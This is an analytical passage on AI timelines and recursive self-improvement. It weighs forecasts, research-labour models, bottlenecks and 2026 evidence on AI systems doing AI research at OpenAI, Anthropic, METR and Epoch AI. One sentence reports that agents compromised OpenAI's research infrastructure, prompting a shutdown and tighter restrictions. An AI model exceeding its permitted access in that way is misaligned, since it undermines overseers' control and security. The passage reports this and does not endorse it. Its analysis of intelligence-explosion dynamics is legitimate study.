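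Differences in definition can't easily explain a gap of several decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the XPT, included experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75 per cent, but the Direct Approach model gives 53 per cent with some of their own estimates as inputs. The experts put the chance at 16 per cent, and the model gives 65 per cent with their inputs.

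Part of this gap comes from a simplification in Epoch AI's model, which counts transformative AI as having arrived once there is enough computing to train it. For a real transformation, companies would also have to build the system and people would have to put it to use. But a few years of delay would not explain a drop from 53 per cent to 3.75 per cent. The superforecasters must mostly have doubted that enough computing would produce such a machine at all, or that the machine would change the world as much as the definition requires.

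| Forecast | What has to happen | When people made it | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A weakly general AI system | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus | An AI passes a long, informed, adversarial Turing test | October 2025 | May 2029 |
| Epoch AI | Enough computing to train transformative AI | 2023, last revised in January 2024 | 2029 |
| Metaculus | A general AI system, including robotics | October 2026 | November 2030 |
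| XPT superforecasters | Transformative AI | After the 2022 tournament | After 2070, if ever |

### The case for much later dates

Liu used the Direct Approach to argue that current kinds of language models won't pass a full Turing test. With a slowdown factor of 10 and a judge who wants odds of 10 to 1, he calculated that GPT-4 would go undetected for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. Producing a 4,000-word paper, which is 27 times as long, would take about two billion times as much computing. Liu assumed that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, so the project would cost about $20 quadrillion, or 200 years of the world's economic output. If humanity devoted half of its output to the project, it would finish in 2133.

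The calculation is correct given its assumptions, but it holds the price of computing at its 2023 level. Epoch AI's starting estimate is that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, algorithms alone would cut it by a factor of two billion in about 23 years, by the mid-2040s, and cheaper chips and bigger budgets would bring the date forward. But Epoch AI assumes that the gains from algorithms eventually run out, so they might not provide the full reduction.

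A better reply is that nobody needs to build AGI by scaling up text imitation. Liu himself concluded that the first AGI would not be a scaled-up text imitator and would need something more, such as better data or a better architecture. His calculation is a strong argument against waiting for perfect imitation, but a much weaker one against machines that learn to do research in some other way.

The superforecasters' scepticism is harder to answer, because it does not depend on one scaling law. The 2023 paper that estimates the power plants needed for an AGI workforce is similarly sceptical, and puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 per cent. Both forecasts were made before GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed short Turing tests. The sceptics may have changed their minds since, but passes that relied on slang and personas give them little reason to.

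The date on which a machine passes the test may also be a poor guide to when AI starts to affect science. Samotsvety noted that a very valuable AI could still fail the test. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* added that an AI might pass but have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it cost too much to replace human workers.

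## The research-labour argument and its model of many researchers working at once

How much a machine that can do research labour speeds up science will depend on how well a hundred or a million copies of it can work at the same time. Economists have a standard equation for this, and much of the disagreement is about two of its exponents.

### Good, Solomonoff and Karnofsky

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object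 to the word "unquestionably", because the explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the machines have to wait for something other than intelligence.

Good wrote about a single very clever machine, but in 1985 Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of AI, described a growing community of machine researchers. Their research makes computers cheaper, so the same budget buys more machine researchers, who make computers cheaper still. If the first halving of the price takes four years, the community is then twice as big. If it also works twice as fast, the next halving takes two years, the one after that takes one, and so on. The total never exceeds eight years, so on paper the community becomes infinitely large by the end of the eighth year.

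This is called hyperbolic growth. The philosopher Thorstad describes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* as the most common model of an intelligence explosion. In one example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The infinity is a sign that one of the model's assumptions must fail before month 18, and the useful question is how early that happens.

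Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took up the argument in a series of essays in 2021. For most of history, he wrote, more people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food and goods, and these supported more people. This feedback loop ended when richer families stopped having more children. He argued that AI systems that could automate science would restore it, because a richer society could pay for more of them, and they would produce more ideas. His version of the argument doesn't require a machine that passes the Turing test, because the systems only have to do the work that advances science and technology.

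### The standard equation

The equation comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research labour)^λ × (technology level)^−β

- The growth rate is the percentage by which technology improves in a year.
- Research labour is the number of researchers at work, human or artificial.
- λ (lambda) measures how well they work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.
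- The technology level measures how good the technology already is. For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues use the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given standard. The computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so the technology level rose 700-fold.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once the technology is twice as good.

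There is good evidence that β is above zero. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy catches go first. For each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than 40 drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept it going from 1971 to 2014 by spending far more on researchers and equipment, even as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Stricter testing rules may explain part of the fall in drug approvals per dollar, but they can't explain the fall in the productivity of chip research.

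If the number of researchers rises a hundredfold, the pace of progress depends mainly on λ. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises 10 times (100^0.5), and a decade's progress takes a year. If λ is 0.7, the pace rises about 25 times (100^0.7), and the decade's progress takes less than five months. These values are illustrations, because nobody has a firm estimate of λ. The uncertainty grows with the number of researchers. With a million times as many, the pace rises 1,000 times if λ is 0.5 and nearly 16,000 times if it is 0.7.

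A single increase in the number of researchers may produce a very large burst of progress, but the higher pace doesn't last unless the number keeps growing. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the hundredfold team starts at 10 times the old pace. Its pace falls to five times the old pace once the technology level has doubled, and to the old pace once the technology is ten times as good.

After the burst, progress depends on where additional researchers come from. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the case where they come from additional chips. AGI can do all scientific work in his model, but each task eventually needs a fixed amount of computing. The supply of computing grows at its own steady rate, and technology eventually grows at that rate divided by β. If computing grew by 20 per cent a year and β were 2, technology would improve by 10 per cent a year. That would be much faster than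 today in most fields, and it could continue even if the human population shrank, but it would not keep accelerating.

Restrepo gets this result partly because research in his model never reduces the computing power needed to run an artificial researcher. If better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, the loop that Solomonoff described returns.

### If a tenth of the work cannot be hastened

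Research also includes steps that more thinkers don't shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, borrows a formula for this from computer engineering, where it is known as Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work goes S times faster and the rest goes at the old speed, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Doing 40 per cent of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only about 65 per cent faster. Even if nine-tenths of the work took no time, the remaining tenth would take as long as before, so the whole could go at most ten times as fast.

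The table below combines the two formulas. Adding researchers speeds up nine-tenths of the work by an amount that depends on λ, while the remaining tenth stays at its old speed.

| Researchers | λ = 0.5, all work speeds up | λ = 0.5, a tenth does not | λ = 0.7, all work speeds up | λ = 0.7, a tenth does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.2× | 2.6× | 5× | 3.6× |
| 100 times | 10× | 5.3× | 25× | 7.4× |
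| 10,000 times | 100× | 9.2× | 630× | 9.9× |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000× | 9.9× | 16,000× | just under 10× |

If a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, neither the value of λ nor the number of researchers makes much difference once the headcount is large. Going from 10,000 times as many researchers to a million times as many adds less than 10 per cent to the pace. The share of the work that cannot be sped up is therefore a better guide to whether AI will speed up a given science than the number of copies of the AI that could run.

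In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones builds a fuller model of the same kind. He finds that the speed-up in any field depends mainly on what share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

Duraisamy calls his own calculation simplistic, and it does treat the share of research that cannot be sped up as permanent. Researchers who have ample capacity for thought but must wait for experiments would presumably plan fewer and better experiments, or replace some of them with simulations. If they cut that share from a tenth to a fiftieth, the limit on the speed-up would rise from 10 times to 50. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) make a related point about the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, finding that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth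 if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That condition may be hard to meet in sciences where the slow step depends on a living organism. Even with a limit of 10 times, though, science could make a century of progress in ten years.

### Forethought's condition for AI software

The loop has the best chance in AI software, because researchers there mostly write and test code. Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which examines what would happen if AI systems could do all of this research while the number of chips stayed the same.

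On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers. Research labour then rises in step with the technology level, so one can replace the other in the standard equation:

growth rate of software = constant × (technology level)^(λ − β)

As the software improves, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Forethought summarises this as r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Here r is λ divided by β, so progress accelerates by itself when r is greater than 1.

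Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which each artificial researcher writes one paper a month. The first researcher needs two papers to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes 50 per cent more papers than the last, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles from one doubling to the next.

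Software could improve dramatically even if progress fizzled. If software took a month to double when full automation began, an r of 0.7 would make each doubling take 35 per cent longer than the last, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, each doubling would take 63 per cent as long as the last, so the next three would take about 19, 12 and 8 days.

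Forethought thinks a starting pace of one doubling every month or two is plausible, compared with one about every six months before automation. With λ at 0.5, that three- to sixfold speed-up would take only nine to 36 times as many researchers, far fewer than the number of copies Forethought expects to be available. The assumption about the starting pace is therefore fairly modest, but the estimates of r are weaker.

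| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90 per cent range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch AI produced all of these estimates except the last, which Forethought calculated by dividing a typical 28 per cent yearly gain in efficiency by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Forethought advises particular caution with that estimate. Close to half of the algorithm families in the underlying study had hardly improved.

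The table has no estimate for language models, although a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggested that their r was at least as high as that for image recognition. Most of the estimates are based on the number of researchers and assume that all are equally good, which may be wrong for a field that grew as quickly as AI. The image recognition estimate is also based on how efficiently a model can be trained, while the toy model depends on how efficiently a model can be run.

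Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. This range allows for two things that the estimates leave out. Improvements made after training multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that no efficiency figure captures might raise it by a similar factor. It is reasonable to allow for both, but the factors are guesses, and together they could raise an r of 0.5 to 2.

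A more serious problem is that AI companies were buying many more chips throughout the period these figures cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from the extra experiments those chips made possible. Larger machines also gave researchers new easy ideas to find, since some algorithms only work at a scale nobody could try before. Neither source of progress would be available with a fixed number of chips. Forethought therefore lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes, and concludes only that a self-sustaining acceleration is "at least decently likely".

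Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, as Moore's law describes. Keeping up that rate took about 18 times as much research at the end as at the beginning, or a little over four doublings. Transistor counts therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which is an r of about 5. Forethought reports a similar figure for graphics chips. An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with runaway progress. Chip progress did not speed up in this way because better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers.

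Cunningham and colleagues tried a more direct calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. A rough estimate based on reports by engineers at AI companies puts the gain at about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and it seems to be rising. This doesn't contradict Forethought, whose condition applies only after AI has taken over all the research, because people still do some of the work today and slow down the rest.

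*From AGI to ASI (2026)* is more cautious about both possibilities. It says the dynamics of self-improvement are poorly understood, and suggests that the process might fizzle out because people cannot produce good feedback and evaluation quickly enough.

Even a strong feedback loop in AI software might do little for the other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, and the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A system could become very good at improving its own training code and remain mediocre at designing a drug trial.

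### Trammell's limit on working in parallel

Under the standard equation, a laboratory can go as fast as it wants if it has enough researchers. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. A bakery that doubles its ovens, bakers and flour can bake twice as much bread. But as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, two research teams that do the same work produce almost nothing extra, because a result only needs to be discovered once.

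His main example is a factory that makes robots. It can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the staff. Somebody must find an improvement, install it and test it, and then probably repeat this several more times. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many ideas at once, but extra engineers have to wait until somebody builds one.

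Trammell therefore adds a second input. Effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer:

- the raw inputs, including researchers
- "parallelization technology", the means of dividing, carrying out, coordinating and combining their work

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and its tools and methods can keep at most 20,000 productive. If artificial researchers bring the total to 100,000, the last 80,000 contribute nothing. With λ at 0.5, the pace of research rises by a factor of the square root of 20, or about 4.5, whereas the standard equation gives a factor of 10. Going faster requires better tools and methods, and developing those is also a research problem.

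What happens in the long run depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell considers three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research inputs grows. The ceiling never matters for long and the standard result holds, including an explosion if the other conditions are right.
2. It improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs. There is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
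3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

In the standard equation, the ceiling replaces research labour whenever the ceiling is lower. Growth then speeds up only if the ceiling, raised to the power λ, rises faster than the technology level raised to the power β. Forethought's test compares only the growth of software with the growth of research, so it leaves out this condition. An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

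Trammell gives two reasons for expecting a ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments have steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so additional chips allow more runs at the same time but don't make each run arbitrarily short. Trying every possible version of a model at once would avoid this sequence, but it isn't feasible. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's ten trillion weights could take only two values, storing all the possible versions with today's technology would need a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

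The second reason is that somebody has to coordinate the thinking. A million researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their findings. Copies of one model are badly suited to this at present because they tend to share the same biases. If one copy overlooks a promising idea because of how it was trained, the others may well overlook it too. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though this is hard to test.

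He also grants machine researchers several advantages. New copies can start with everything their colleagues know and can share code and experiment logs, which could produce a large one-off increase in the number that can work together. Unlike human researchers, they presumably won't leave to found a rival company and keep their results secret. Each copy can also become more intelligent, which helps even if the number of copies stays the same. Copies currently think more alike than people do, but developers may eventually be able to train them to differ more than people do.

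*The Novelty Bottleneck (2026)* goes much further than Trammell. It treats insight as essentially serial, so extra copies don't help at all with new ideas, and progress on them depends on how fast each machine thinks. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of successive insights into less than four days. The claim about copies seems too strong, since independent groups of human scientists do find different things. But the distinction between speed and number is useful, because on today's hardware, such as the sixteen-chip machine described earlier, extra copies are easier to get than extra speed.

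Trammell thinks automation will still probably lead to a technological explosion, and that the limit will not necessarily delay it. But he thinks forecasts of its timing leave out a quantity nobody has measured. To measure it, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with the same deadline. The ceiling is the point where additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and better coordination tools should move it. Until somebody runs this experiment, a forecast that multiplies the pace of research by the number of available copies relies on the least tested part of the model.

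### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

An artificial researcher also uses chips that could be running an experiment. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, makes this the main objection to the intelligence explosion. Forecasts often assume that a company will train a model on a large cluster of chips and then run millions of copies on the same cluster, which leaves open where it would train the next model. The article's very rough guess is that about 60 per cent of an AI company's chips serve customers, 20 to 30 per cent train the next model and 10 per cent run experiments. Any chips for artificial researchers would probably have to come from the 10 per cent used for experiments.

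This matters if experiments limit progress more than ideas do. The article quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who thought the programme might go five times faster with ten times as much computing. In the standard equation, that implies an exponent of about 0.7 on computing. A company that gave half of its experimental chips to artificial researchers would then slow down by about 38 per cent. To make up for this, the new researchers would have to make the remaining experiments about 60 per cent more productive, by choosing better ones or learning more from each. The DeepMind figure was an offhand guess in an interview, so the calculation only shows how large the trade-off could be.

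The article concludes that if a machine's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, a company should run no copies of it. This goes too far, because a single session on a shared machine uses little computing and could save far more computing than it uses if it catches a bug before a large experiment starts. The objection is much stronger against running millions of copies, which would use a lot of chips and soon produce more ideas than anyone could test.

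Forethought has several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for experiments as well as for running AI researchers, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments each year. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Some kinds of improvement, such as better prompts or software around the model, need few large experiments.

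The first reply is less convincing if the important experiments are close to the size of the best current model. When better algorithms let a company build a better model on the same chips, a full-size experiment still takes as many chips as before, so the company can't run more of these experiments, however many researchers it can run. The reply then depends on small experiments being a reliable guide to large ones, and the GPT-4 result shows this only for some properties of one model.

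Training time raises a similar difficulty, because the most powerful models train for months and each generation might have to wait for the last to finish. Forethought suggests using part of every gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make the next model ten times as large in computing terms and still train it in a third of the time. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. That is plausible as long as efficiency keeps improving that quickly, which is what the research-labour model is supposed to predict.

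### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Forethought and Trammell disagree about whether particular loops would be strong enough. An intelligence explosion needs growth that keeps accelerating until machines are far beyond human intelligence. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such growth at all. He regards the claim that it will happen as extraordinary, and puts the burden of proof on the people who make it.

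Thorstad is right to warn against extending a curve. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad finds the same mistake in an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who supposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when none of the easy ideas had been found. It also seems odd to call the gap between Turing and an average designer small.

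Thorstad's argument about performance is weaker. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves. If intelligence improves in the same way, ever-faster growth in intelligence would need impossibly fast growth in computing. But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are designed so that every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Scientists care more about whether the machine can solve a problem that people cannot than about either number.

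Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and nobody can suddenly build mines and power stations thousands of times faster. These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that depends on better hardware. Forethought's scenario avoids most of these limits by keeping the hardware fixed. But software must also have a limit on any given set of chips, and r must fall towards zero as software approaches it. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to be only just above human ability. Thorstad would probably answer that having no reason to expect a nearby limit is not evidence that the limit is far away.

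Most of this does not undermine the claim about science, because Thorstad is arguing against growth over many orders of magnitude. He accepts that falling research productivity may be no great obstacle to going "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". Sustaining ten times the present pace of science for ten years would require enough capable artificial researchers, useful ways to divide the work among them, and not too many experiments that still take as long as they did before. It would not require hyperbolic growth or a machine that improves itself.

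## AI systems doing AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that build AI are the first place to look for the speed-up that the research-labour argument predicts, because much of their research is writing code and running experiments on chips, which software can do without hands. They can also use their newest models before anyone else. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of this work their models now do. Nobody has shown that any of these models could pass a full Turing test, so the figures don't cover the first step of the argument. They are evidence about whether machines can do research labour and whether more of it speeds up research.

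### OpenAI's automated research intern

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses this term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

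The announcement gives no success rate that a system must reach to count as an intern. OpenAI supports the claim with several measurements of how its research staff use coding agents, which are models that write and run programs on their own. For example, by mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays (about 25 hours) for every workday of human labour, up from less than one workday before June.

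An agent can run for hours without achieving anything, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If each agent workday were worth a full day of a researcher's time, OpenAI would have 4.1 times as much research labour as without agents. By the standard equation, its research would then go about twice as fast if λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel, is 0.5, and 2.7 times as fast if λ is 0.7. Even this generous assumption predicts a fairly modest speed-up, and any work that agents can't speed up would lower it further.

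OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days, which is longer than any task in that range.

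The classifier's results leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is a reasonable way to count successes, but it probably excludes many of the tasks most like open-ended research, where finding out whether an idea was any good can take weeks. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they presumably learn which tasks agents do well. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He and OpenAI may be describing different sets of tasks, or they may disagree about how much of the change in the results is noise.

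Most of what agents write at OpenAI is still code, though since January 2026 they have also provided more technical help and done more monitoring of training runs. High-level planning is a tiny fraction of their output. Counting tokens understates planning, since it takes one sentence to drop a project with thousands of lines of code, but the pattern fits OpenAI's statement that people still make the decisions.

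The clearest sign that agents save people time, though a small one, is that researchers now post fewer requests for help on one of the main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI had acquired many more chips by then, so agents were not the only cause.

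### Anthropic's index and the company's pace

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads". The company defines leading as carrying out the work under human supervision. By this measure, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings. A model might overrate work by a similar model, or miss mistakes that it would also make. Comparing a sample of the ratings with human ratings would make the 26 per cent figure easier to trust, although human staff have biases too and could hardly rate so much work by hand. The rise since February is too large for a moderate bias in the ratings to explain.

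Anthropic also looked for an effect on its overall pace of progress and found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Amdahl's law shows how this can be consistent with the index. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The speedup is the same if people do as much work as before and Claude's 26 per cent is all additional. To double the pace, Claude would also have to make the remaining 74 per cent go about one and a half times as fast.

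Claude does help with the rest, so the speed-up could be larger than 1.35. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If code were what limited progress, the company should have noticed progress speed up by much more than a factor of two. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review all the code Claude writes, so until something else can do the reviewing, writing code faster mostly adds to the backlog.

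The supply of chips also limits AI research. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. In the following week, according to OpenAI, computing for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but the same kind of training on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

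AI labour can also delay a company's work, and running totals of agent workdays don't subtract the lost time. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task they can handle. It gives a model tasks of many lengths, where the length is the time a skilled person needs, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released that August. (METR has since corrected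 its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.)

In 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The essay describes the model as able to work for 16 hours, which is easy to misread because the figure is how long the tasks would take a person. The model may finish them in far less time, and it fails half the tasks of that length.

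The newest values are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. To locate a horizon, testers need some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. If a collection had only four tasks that would take a person longer than 16 hours, and a model completed two of them, one more success or failure would change the estimate greatly. If the model completed all four, testers could not set an upper limit on its horizon. METR says that Mythos Preview is at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks, and it treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

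A longer suite of tasks would fix the measurement, but it would not show that a model can do original research, where nobody can supply the correct result in advance. Testers can score METR's tasks, like most tests of this kind, by a fixed rule, and models have improved very quickly on such tests. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model must reproduce the results of a published paper using its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had little room left to improve on the test fifteen months later.

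### Two papers that the original researchers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving an agent the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public and asking it to write its own paper. The people who wrote the original, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because the original was not yet public, the agent could not have looked up the findings or learnt them in training.

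Two groups with papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, took part. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given unexpected kinds of data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, credit for renting chips, and full access to a computer and the web.

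The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas got 2 and the paper on tables got 1. The reviewers criticized poorly motivated experiments and nearly impenetrable writing. The reviewer of the second paper said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would.

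The agents were much better at the engineering. They surveyed earlier papers, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question from Kirgis and colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also started with hypotheses similar to those of the human researchers, and they produced a minor result that interested a reviewer. Training a model on a harmful style alone did not make its behaviour harmful more broadly, which the reviewer had not expected.

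The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, dropped it when the result was poor, and repeated this until it reached its least interesting idea. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for model use.

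The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, but the extra criticism did not help. The reviewer rejected the drafts in all fifteen rounds and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. But it mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents responded to both by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A human researcher would probably have questioned the whole design after fifteen rejections. Kirgis and colleagues add that the AI reviewer may not have been a good judge either, since it assessed only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

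The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. This probably didn't decide the outcome, because both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, although the agents had instructions about length, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for that without a review. Blind review has its own problems. When NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two separate committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many AI papers and publicise only the ones that get in.

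A more serious weakness is that the sample was only two papers, which can't represent AI research as a whole. However, a further run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, showed nearly all the same failures. Both companies have released stronger models since. The result is good evidence that in mid-2026 an agent could do a research engineer's work and still be a poor researcher, but it is weak evidence about agents in 2027.

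Some evidence suggests that the models' judgement is improving. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But choosing well when someone has pointed out a decision is easier than noticing, days into a project, that the plan has to change.

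### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has run the most recent tests, on newer models. Its staff took tasks from their own jobs and graded the models' work by hand, to the standard they expect of each other. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

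A score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that the models could replace 65 per cent of the staff. If a report meets two-thirds of the requirements, somebody has to find and supply the missing third, which may take nearly as long as writing the report. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* page, the models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at the more open-ended parts of the work.

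The second round, in November, tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can therefore lead on a broad collection of tests and still fall short of what an ordinary research job requires.

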